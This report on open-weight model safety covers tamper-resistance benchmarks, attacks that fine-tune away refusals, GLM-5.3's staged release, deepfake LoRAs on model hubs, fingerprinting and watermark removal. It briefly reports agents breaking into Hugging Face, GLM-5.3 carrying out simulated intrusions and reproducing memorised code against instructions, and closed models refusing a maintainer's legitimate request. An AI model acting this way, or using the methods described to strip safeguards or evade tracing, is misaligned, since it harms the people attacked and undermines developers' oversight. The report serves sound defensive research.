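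### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) applied NPO to a model with 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned it on 60 examples of hazard-related biology. The model's score on the biology test rose to 63%. With the paper's extra protection, it rose to only 36%, not far above chance. The difference is large, but 60 examples is a very small attack, and the defence's developers ran the test themselves.

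Results like this are hard to compare because each group picks its own attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, and for each combination of model and attack they made 40 attempts to find the best settings. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge poses little threat.

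Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Ordinary Llama 3 scored 0.88, and the TAR version scored 0.76, the clearest improvement among the five defended models. But before any attack, the TAR version scored 18% on general knowledge, compared with about 45% for ordinary Llama 3. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights suggested that larger models were just as easy to alter.

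Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and none of the defences reliably withstood the full set of attacks. The defences did better when the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. Once tuned, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut the score of one version of Llama 3 only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82.

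The weaker attack resembles what might happen if a company fine-tuned a model without noticing a few bad examples in its data. Defences that fail against a determined attacker could still be worthwhile for that company, provided they don't make the model much worse at its intended task. Another defence, CRL, slightly reduced the harm from innocent fine-tuning (0.35 to 0.26) but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

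Casper and colleagues reached a similar judgement from the wider literature. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples or steps, but independent tests support resistance to only several hundred steps. Rosati and colleagues found even less resistance when they attacked nine earlier safeguards, including TAR and RepNoise, on a newer Llama model. At some settings, an average of 70 steps or fewer raised the score on hazard-related biology above 60%.

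Since d in the formula is hard to increase, Rosati and colleagues targeted L instead. Their method, SpecDef, rewrites a few of the model's layers to greatly increase how sharply the error curves as the weights change, then adds other layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. As a result, ordinary fine-tuning has to take such small steps that it makes almost no progress. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds, whereas TAR needs hundreds of rounds of simulated attacks.

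Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. This limit applies to their own method and to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. They therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidents, and think that stopping motivated attackers will take something different. SpecDef also limits access, because it slows all fine-tuning. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as someone trying to remove the refusals.

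Testing has improved since 2024. *TamperTest*, a framework presented at a 2026 workshop, tracks a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, so testers can tell whether a safeguard fails at once or weakens slowly.

### Encrypted weights and hardware locks

Another option is to stop people from running or changing the weights freely. A hardware lock ties a model to particular secure chips, which check for permission before running it. Casper and colleagues think the specialised equipment could be too expensive for smaller developers, and the infrastructure would be difficult to maintain as models and chips change. A developer could also publish weights in encrypted form and use homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with data it cannot read. Users would run the model themselves, but the developer would have to encrypt each input first and could refuse.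 Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than any leading open model has. Nobody could run either kind of model independently, so neither would be open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues see both ideas as possible steps before a full release, useful at best in niche applications.

### What partial resistance is worth

A safeguard that survives a few hundred steps of fine-tuning will stop some people. Someone who has never fine-tuned a model may give up after a failed attempt, and a company is less likely to remove the refusals by mistake. The safeguard delays an experienced person only briefly. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues'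 experiment at about $200.

That price is for a small model. Each step costs more on a larger one, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size. If that number also rises, safeguards might become a serious expense for anyone attacking the largest models, but if it falls, the protection could shrink as models become more dangerous.

Once one person removes a model's safeguards and uploads the altered copy, anyone can use it. To prevent deliberate misuse, a safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish the result, and so far none has done so in independent tests.

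## Does releasing a model in stages help?

A developer that can't build lasting safeguards into a model's weights can still decide when to publish them. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights last or not at all. This is meant to give defenders time to prepare and let the developer see how people use the model while it can still revoke their access.

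| Step | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Chosen experts probe the model or use it to check their own systems | The weights, the logs and the choice of testers |
| Monitored interface | Anyone with an account can send requests | The weights, filters and logs, and the power to suspend accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train the model on their own data, on the provider's machines | The same, though customers may be able to weaken the refusals |
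| Approved downloads | Approved applicants run and modify their own copies | Who receives a copy, but little after that |
| Public weights | Anyone can run, modify and share the model | The licence, and the service on the developer's own machines |

Hosted fine-tuning is the least familiar of these steps. Thinking Machines sells it through its Tinker service. Customers supply the data, choose how to measure the model's errors and write the training procedure, while the company keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which has a commercial interest in this step, argues that it gives customers most of the benefits of openness. The company acknowledges that people can do more harm with a model they can fine-tune than with one they can only query, but the provider can still monitor use, keep its filters running and revoke access. A hospital that adapted a model this way would have to send its training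 data to the provider, and would lose the model if the service closed.

Approved downloads give the developer much less control, because an approved applicant gets a complete copy of the model and can pass it on. On Hugging Face, the owner of a model can require people to apply for the files. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page, uses a copy of a real application form for security companies, and someone reviews each request by hand.

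Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the weights. Meta could still screen applicants, but anyone it turned down could now get a copy elsewhere.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published a replica of the largest version in August. The nine months gave people time to study the smaller models, but nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

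### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the problem to training in which the model's cyber abilities developed "faster than we expected". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai did not intend the model to become so much better at exploiting them.

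GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from further training. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, someone with Z.ai's methods and enough computing power could have made similar gains without waiting for the new release, though few people have either.

The table shows Z.ai's published results. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code, and the other two benchmarks test whether it can build working attacks.

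| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 (six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 on CyberGym amounts to about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. Its gains in building attacks are much larger, though it remained well behind the closed models. Z.ai adjusted the six hours on ExploitGym for each model's usual speed, so they are not actual elapsed time. *GLM-5.3*, an article from the Italian IT company noze, adds that Z.ai does not list the two American models among those it tested itself on ExploitGym, so their figures probably came from elsewhere.

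### How Z.ai used the two weeks

Z.ai reserved GLM-5.3's most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, who worked with the model in controlled settings. Reports differ on what everyone else could use. DeepLearning.AI's article lists the model as available at launch to subscribers and through Z.ai's API, but *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners.

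*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

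Z.ai also opened a public register of vulnerabilities on launch day. It listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, with 1,097 of them rated critical or high. Axios reports that Z.ai credited its GLM models in general with finding the flaws, although many headlines credited GLM-5.3 with all of them.

People outside Z.ai did much of the work. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities among Z.ai's partners, along with security groups such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. An earlier article, noze's *GLM-5.3*, reports that the company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%) and laboratories at the two universities submitted another 537. The total therefore reflects what a large group of specialists could do with Z.ai's models, which is more than a novice could do with a downloaded copy.

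### Was two weeks enough to fix the flaws?

Releasing a model in stages almost certainly does not help. On 18 August, the register listed 53 flaws as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo. An embargo keeps a flaw's details secret, usually so that the software's maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it.

Some embargoed flaws may already have had fixes, and maintainers may have learned of some before the launch. But if most were still unfixed, maintainers would have had to fix almost 240 a day to finish by 28 August. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw. Users then have to install the fix, which can take much longer.

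Even if the register of flaws is kept secret, attackers can find the same flaws by running the model on the same open-source code once the weights are public. A short delay in releasing the weights helps most when a few large companies need to fix a few serious flaws, and least when thousands of reports go to projects that may depend on volunteers.

Z.ai gave these maintainers some help by launching OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3, and offering scans to open-source projects. This lets a small project check its code without buying hardware, but the scans also add to the list of flaws that someone has to fix.

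### The weights and the licence

Z.ai announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported the next day. noze dates the files to 25 August, which would make the delay even shorter.

A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out shortly before Z.ai's announcement. It has 321 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for the full model, and needs much less hardware. By 2 September, Hugging Face had recorded about 441,000 downloads of Flash and 94,000 of the full model. Z.ai's published cyber scores are for the full model, so they don't show how much of that model's hacking ability Flash has.

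Flash has the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. The full model's licence is nearly as permissive, and allows people to modify, fine-tune and sell it. It adds one condition for companies that offer the model as a hosted service and, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. They must pass a security review before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition does not cover a company that builds the model into a feature of its own product or only forwards requests to another host.

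The review therefore applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have the staff and systems to watch for abuse. Small hosts with no monitoring and criminals running the model privately can skip it.

Hardware is more of an obstacle. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the uncompressed files at 1,508 gigabytes. The smallest compressed version is 217 gigabytes but clearly loses quality, and a Mac Studio costing a little over €10,000 can just about load a better one. Cornelißen argues that anyone who can afford this could have paid $20 for access to a closed model, so the release helps attackers less than headlines suggest. But Cornelißen acknowledges that a closed model may refuse, as one open-source maintainer found when a commercial model would not analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software.

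### The dispute with OpenAI

On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Both facts weaken Brockman's standing to give this warning, but it could still be right.

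Z.ai had argued for openness at the launch, saying that a world with open "attack surfaces" also needs an "open shield". The Hugging Face break-in gave it a good example, because Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 only after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help.

DeepLearning.AI responded to the alarm by pointing out that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench. That result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark. Nathan Lambert, in a post quoted by traeai, called the release "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". If he is right, staging can affect only how soon attackers get these capabilities and how well defenders have prepared by then.

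### What outside testers found

At least four organisations outside Z.ai published tests of GLM-5.3, all after the weights were public. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. By contrast, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had helped test Kimi K3 before that model's weights were released.

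Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they also expected it to help defenders.

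The security company Irregular also found little resistance in GLM-5.3, so that finding does not rest only on Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular ran the released weights through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model. It first saw a closed model make this kind of progress in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

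Irregular's tests also raise a doubt about GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws. In a separate exercise, researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined, and the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when they told it not to. Scores on tests that use public code, such as CyberGym, may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on private code. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so comparisons between models may be less affected than the scores themselves.

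Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the large improvement in building attacks. Its evaluation, published on 30 October, found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The day after the release, Cornelißen wrote that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved. The later tests suggest the delay did little to improve the model's refusals.

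These experiments show what GLM-5.3 can do but don't tell us how criminals have used it. Axios reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but researchers had found the attack before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Misuse of downloaded copies could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Evidence instead of a date

Z.ai fixed the length of its delay in advance. Thinking Machines proposes that a developer should widen access only when the evidence supports it, and should be willing to stop before publishing the weights. It wants each stage to produce some of that evidence:

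- Selected defenders use the model early to find weaknesses and fix them.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build better tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
- Vetted safety researchers examine the weights directly, to learn how the safeguards fail.
- The public uses a monitored version, so the developer can see what kinds of misuse people attempt before it gives up control.

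For GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have waited until maintainers had fixed a certain share of the critical flaws, or until outsiders had tested a version without refusals. It could also have studied the malicious requests that reached its service. Any of these would have been more informative than waiting two weeks, but each could have taken months.

Thinking Machines admits that it does not yet have a complete standard for staged release. It has not settled what evidence should justify the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what should halt the release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish more detailed criteria. Without such criteria, a developer can decide that whatever evidence it already has is enough.

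Commercial pressure makes this more likely. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, described Z.ai's finances as "completely unsustainable" when GLM-5.3 came out. A company in that position has good reason to get a popular model to customers quickly. There is also a safety argument for moving quickly. Thinking Machines points out that what defenders learn from a model becomes outdated as newer models appear.

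### When a delay is worth having

Staging works only if defenders use the time, early access does not leak and the developer can still stop.

Defenders used the time before GLM-5.3's release, but staging the release provided little of that time. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models, and Z.ai's staged release added only two weeks. Those two weeks mattered more to organisations outside Anthropic's programme, provided they could get access to GLM-5.3 or its scanning service.

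The risk of a leak depends mainly on what early users receive. Z.ai's partners tested the model in controlled settings, which is safer than sending out files as Meta did with LLaMA. Leaks are harder to prevent when researchers need to examine the weights. A developer can have them work on its own machines, but this limits which tools they can use and makes them depend on the company they are checking.

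Z.ai could have stopped the release at any point before it published the weights. Announcing a date made this harder, because customers expected a release and a further delay would have looked like a failure. The framework that Z.ai and Concordia published in November allows for suspending a release when the risk is too high, but by then GLM-5.3 had been public for more than two months.

Stopping a staged release also achieves less if another developer soon publishes an equivalent model, as happened with GPT-2. GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at building attacks, so holding it back longer would have kept that extra ability from people without access to closed models, at least until another open model matched it.

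## How are harmful versions found and removed?

After a developer releases a model's weights, other people can still look for harmful versions, remove them from the sites that distribute them and act against the uploaders. The clearest evidence on how well this works concerns image models altered to make sexual pictures of real people. Researchers have counted these models, read the sites' rules and observed what users did after one site changed its rules.

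### Models made to depict real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub mainly for image models. Uploaders on Civitai tag their models, so the researchers collected every model tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022.

About 80% were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files of extra weights that someone adds to a base model. If part of the base model is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, it contains 16 million numbers. Instead of adjusting all of them, the training software can learn two narrow grids, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, and add their product to the original. That leaves 128,000 numbers to train, less than 1% as many. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs of a person, and according to one tutorial, a powerful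 home computer could produce a finished LoRA in 15 minutes.

The people depicted were not all famous. One had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Hawkins and colleagues also manually checked 15,349 versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, leaving out versions that few people had downloaded. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those targeted women. Of the 2,080, Civitai hosted roughly 1,880 and Hugging Face about 200. The problem was growing quickly, and by December 2024, 44% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people.

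These numbers don't show how many of the models were used to make sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid those tags. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and could not count privately shared models.

Public hubs reveal much less about the abuse of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on either site designed to make photorealistic images of minors. Yet the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate this material, according to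 *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026). Such reports come mostly from online services, which can see what their users type and upload but have nothing to report when someone runs an altered model at home.

### What each party can do

Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running series of 4chan threads and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. On 4chan, people mostly shared images and traded models, LoRAs and instructions for making more at home. Reddit was more useful to people without technical skills, because users there advertised "nudify" apps, which undress a person in an uploaded photograph. The researchers identified 54 such apps.

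The table draws on their findings, Casper and colleagues' review of developers' documentation, and an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

| Party | What it can do | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep sexual images and pictures of children apart in the training data | Of six image and video models often used for deepfakes or similar to those that are, two had documentation that mentioned choosing data for safety |
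| Hub | Remove models and suspend uploaders | Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025 |
| Application developer | Refuse such requests and stop rewarding users who recruit others | Mentions of one nudify app on Reddit fell sharply after it claimed the right to cancel users' credits |
| App store | Remove the app | Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexualised deepfakes |
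| Forum or social network | Remove images, links and accounts | None of the ten most active promoters in the Reddit sample had been banned from the forums they used |

The nudify app's case suggests that money matters a great deal at this end of the chain. Two thirds of the Reddit users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. But after one company changed its terms, some disappointed users moved to other apps, so demand remained.

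The 2024 workshop at the Partnership on AI assigned no duties to file-sharing sites, sites that host written guides, or payment companies. Medeiros and colleagues found that the 4chan users depended heavily on file-sharing sites and written guides. They recommend stricter regulation of file-sharing sites, hubs and payment companies, and disrupting the people who teach others. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who shared tools or instructions. That figure alone can't show that the teaching led them to make images, since other users may have had the same help and never made any.

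### What hubs forbid

As of the end of 2024, Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content made or used without the consent of the people shown, as well as any other content published without their consent. Hawkins and colleagues found roughly 200 deepfake models there, and none showed any sign of consent, so most or all probably broke the rules. Since 2024, GitHub, which hosts code for many of these tools, has banned projects designed to make intimate images of people without their consent.

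Civitai's rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. An uploader could offer a LoRA of an actress with a few innocent sample images, and anyone who downloaded it could make whatever pictures of her they liked on their own computer.

Civitai also relied on uploaders to identify their own risky models. Gorwa and Veale (2023) found in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that the site held some models for manual approval, but apparently only if the uploader had tagged them as showing a real person or a minor. Uploaders who make abuse images are unlikely to add those tags.

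Civitai later did better at keeping out models tailored to child sexual abuse material. It reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload them and was removing five to ten a month. These are the company's own figures, but they are consistent with Hawkins and colleagues finding no such models on the site. Civitai was hosting tens of thousands of models of adult women at the same time, which suggests that its rules and priorities limited removals more than its technical ability did.

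In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. Payment companies had already pushed it to tighten its rules, and its card-payment processor had dropped it that month over AI-generated explicit content. President Trump also signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that month, making it a crime in the United States to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Pressure from payment companies probably contributed to the ban, but the events were too close together to separate its influence from the law's.

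Payment companies had far less power over the uploaders. Civitai users could tip one another in a site currency called Buzz, but tips for all the deepfake models together came to only about $1,500. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes how users could also post "bounties", which rewarded another user for meeting a request made with a description and reference images. Even so, the small sum in tips suggests that most uploaders were not motivated by money.

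### Review before upload or after a complaint

A hub that waits for complaints needs a form for reporting models, staff to check the reports and a set of penalties. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that the hub could warn the uploader, require changes, hide the model from search results, suspend the account or report serious cases to the authorities. Waiting for complaints lets ordinary developers publish without delay. But a woman may not know that someone has uploaded a model made to depict her, and by the time she complains, hundreds of people may have a copy.

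Reviewing every model before publication would avoid that delay, but it would be expensive. If a hub received 2,000 uploads a day and each took 15 minutes to check, the work would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. Developers who work in public may also upload many versions of an unfinished model, and each version would have to wait for review.

The reviewers might also miss many harmful models. Srikumar and colleagues envisage them checking the documentation, which an uploader can write to look harmless. Reviewers could run the model instead, but testing whether it makes sexual images of children could itself be a crime.

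A hub can review only the riskiest kinds of upload, which would delay fewer uploads and leave far fewer models to check by hand. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that anyone who uploads a model of a person should have to provide evidence of that person's consent. A translation model or a LoRA for drawing cattle could go up immediately. The hub would still need a way to spot uploaders who hid what their model was for.

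Suspending the busiest uploaders would also help. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded Civitai's "Celebrity" models, and one of them had uploaded 975. About half had uploaded a single model, so the other half accounted for 96% of the total. A suspended user can open a new account, but would have to upload everything again.

Suspensions don't reach most of the people who downloaded those models 14.9 million times, since many downloads require no account.

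### Text models without their refusals

Altered text models are harder to count because no equivalent of Civitai's "Celebrity" tag identifies most of them. Some uploaders advertise that they have disabled a model's safeguards with words such as "uncensored", but others don't, and the same altered model may appear several times in different compressed formats. Casper and colleagues put the number of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands.

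Harmful versions are mixed in with a huge number of ordinary derivatives. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) cites almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, to show how common it is to share edited models. Most of these were presumably harmless, and the total doesn't show how many people wanted a model without refusals. Download counts for a single altered model would not show this either, since one automated system can download the same file repeatedly.

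A hub could test each new text model with a standard set of harmful requests. This takes little computing power for a small model but a lot for one with hundreds of billions of weights. Casper and colleagues note that a large hub may receive thousands of new models a day, and that hubs such as Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break their rules.

Whether a hub should remove what such a test finds is also less clear. As soon as someone uses a LoRA of a real woman to make sexual images of her, there is an identifiable victim. A text model that never refuses may help a criminal write malware or a security team analyse an attack, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after closed models blocked its requests. Hubs have a stronger case for removing versions trained specifically for malicious work, which researchers have also found.

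### Tracing a model to its source

When a hub finds a harmful model, it helps to know which model it came from and whether there are others like it, but the uploader may have renamed the file and left out its history.

A developer can give its model a fingerprint before release to help it recognize derivatives later. For example, it can train the model to answer a meaningless secret phrase with another meaningless phrase. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is probably a derivative. The developer can check this through an app or API without seeing the weights. Other fingerprints are patterns of small changes to the weights, which the developer can look for in a suspect model only if it has that model's weights.

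*Mark Your LLM* (2025) distinguishes fingerprints that identify a model from marks that identify its text. A fingerprint needs to work on only a few secret inputs, while a mark on text has to appear in as many of the model's answers as possible. A stolen or altered model that someone can query directly is therefore easier to identify than the source of an essay.

Researchers can also compare two models that have no deliberate fingerprint. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative remains much more similar to its parent than to a separately trained model. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models are related, and a method that reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone.

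Such comparisons could help a hub find descendants of a dangerous model it has just removed, even if they have other names. But comparing every pair among *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or almost 500,000 for 1,000 models. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and people keep uploading new models.

Some derivatives are hard to place in a family tree. People often merge several models by averaging their weights, which gives the result more than one parent. In distillation, someone trains a new model to imitate another's answers, so the two may behave alike even though their weights are unrelated. Existing methods for tracing a model's origins handle both cases poorly, and few have been tested against someone trying to hide where a model came from. A false match could also lead a hub to remove an innocent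 developer's work.

Even a correct fingerprint match shows only which model someone started from. It cannot identify who altered the model, because everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights and therefore the same fingerprint. Casper and colleagues found no mention of fingerprints or other tracing measures in the documentation of any of the 16 open-weight models they reviewed.

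### Marking what a model produces

A watermark in text is a statistical pattern that a reader doesn't notice but a detector can find. In a common method called KGW, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to choose a favoured part of the vocabulary, such as a quarter of it, before the model picks each new token. It then makes those tokens somewhat more likely. A detector with the key counts how many favoured tokens a text contains and calculates:

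z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of favoured tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary. If γ is a quarter, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 favoured tokens by chance. A text of the same length with 90 would have a z of about 6.5, which is extremely unlikely without a watermark.

This works well when a company runs the model, but anyone running an open model can skip the step. A developer who publishes the weights therefore has to train the pattern into them, so that the model favours the right tokens without extra software. In July 2024, Srikumar and colleagues reported that embedding a watermark in a language model's weights was "not technically feasible".

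Gloaguen and colleagues showed in February 2025 that this was too pessimistic, though the marks were fragile. They put several kinds of watermark into Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, altered the model in ways users commonly do and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows how often the detector recognised the passages when set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text. One version was trained to imitate KGW, and the other used GaussMark, which adds a secret pattern of random noise to some of the weights.

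| What the researchers did to the model | Imitation of KGW | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Compressed its weights to 4 bits each | 98% | 97% |
| Set half the weights to zero | 100% | 97% |
| Merged it half and half with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned all its weights on maths for 500 steps | 75% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned all its weights on general web text for 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
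| Continued to 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

The watermarks easily survived the changes people make to run a model on cheaper hardware. They held up much worse when the researchers trained the model on new text, even though this training was not meant to remove them. They faded fastest in the subject of the new training, so a model fine-tuned on maths kept more of its watermark when writing about the news than when solving equations.

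Gloaguen and colleagues tried to make the KGW watermark last longer by training a much smaller model, GPT-2, on about 9 billion tokens of watermarked examples instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detection rate was at least 91%, compared with 66% after training on 40 million tokens. On general web text the gain was smaller, from 73% to 84% at best. Doing this for a large model would be expensive.

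In December 2025, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, improved on GaussMark. Its detector looks at how the model's weights would have to change to make a given text more likely, then checks whether that change lines up with the secret noise:

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the noise, σ is its typical size, and g is the direction of weight change that would make the text more likely. For text unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve and exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. Stronger noise makes the text easier to recognise but worse to read. MarkTune starts with weak noise, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for text with a high ψ and penalise it when the writing gets worse.

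MarkTune raised the detection rate for Llama 2's news-style text from 71% to 98%, at a 1% false-alarm rate and with almost no loss of quality. After another program lightly paraphrased the text, MarkTune's detection rate was still 84%, compared with 24% for GaussMark. Heavier paraphrasing cut MarkTune's rate to 27%.

Zhao and colleagues also report that much of the mark remained after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. But they used LoRA, which did less damage than full fine-tuning in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. The result therefore doesn't show that MarkTune would survive full fine-tuning, which nearly erased the earlier marks.

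*OpenMarkX* (2025) tested watermarks after merging a marked model half and half with an unmarked one. Its method scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for an earlier method. *OpenStamp* (2026) puts the watermark in the model's last layer and reports better resistance to paraphrasing and fine-tuning than existing methods. Its detector does not yet have a statistical guarantee about false alarms, which a teacher would want before accusing a student of cheating.

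These watermarks can probably identify much of the text from people who run a model unmodified or compressed. Someone determined to avoid detection can still do so by fine-tuning the model, paraphrasing its answers, or using one of the many capable open models already published without a watermark.

Srikumar and colleagues considered watermarks for images, sound and video more promising, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that people who download an image model may be able to remove its watermark. A watermark that survived could help investigators identify the base model used. It would do little for a woman depicted in a fake image, who may suffer much the same harm even if everyone knows it is fake.

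### Reporting incidents

Srikumar and colleagues want developers, hubs and application developers to provide secure ways to report harm, protect employees who raise concerns, and share anonymised cases through collections such as the AI Incident Database. They acknowledge that this works only if people know about the channels and trust them.

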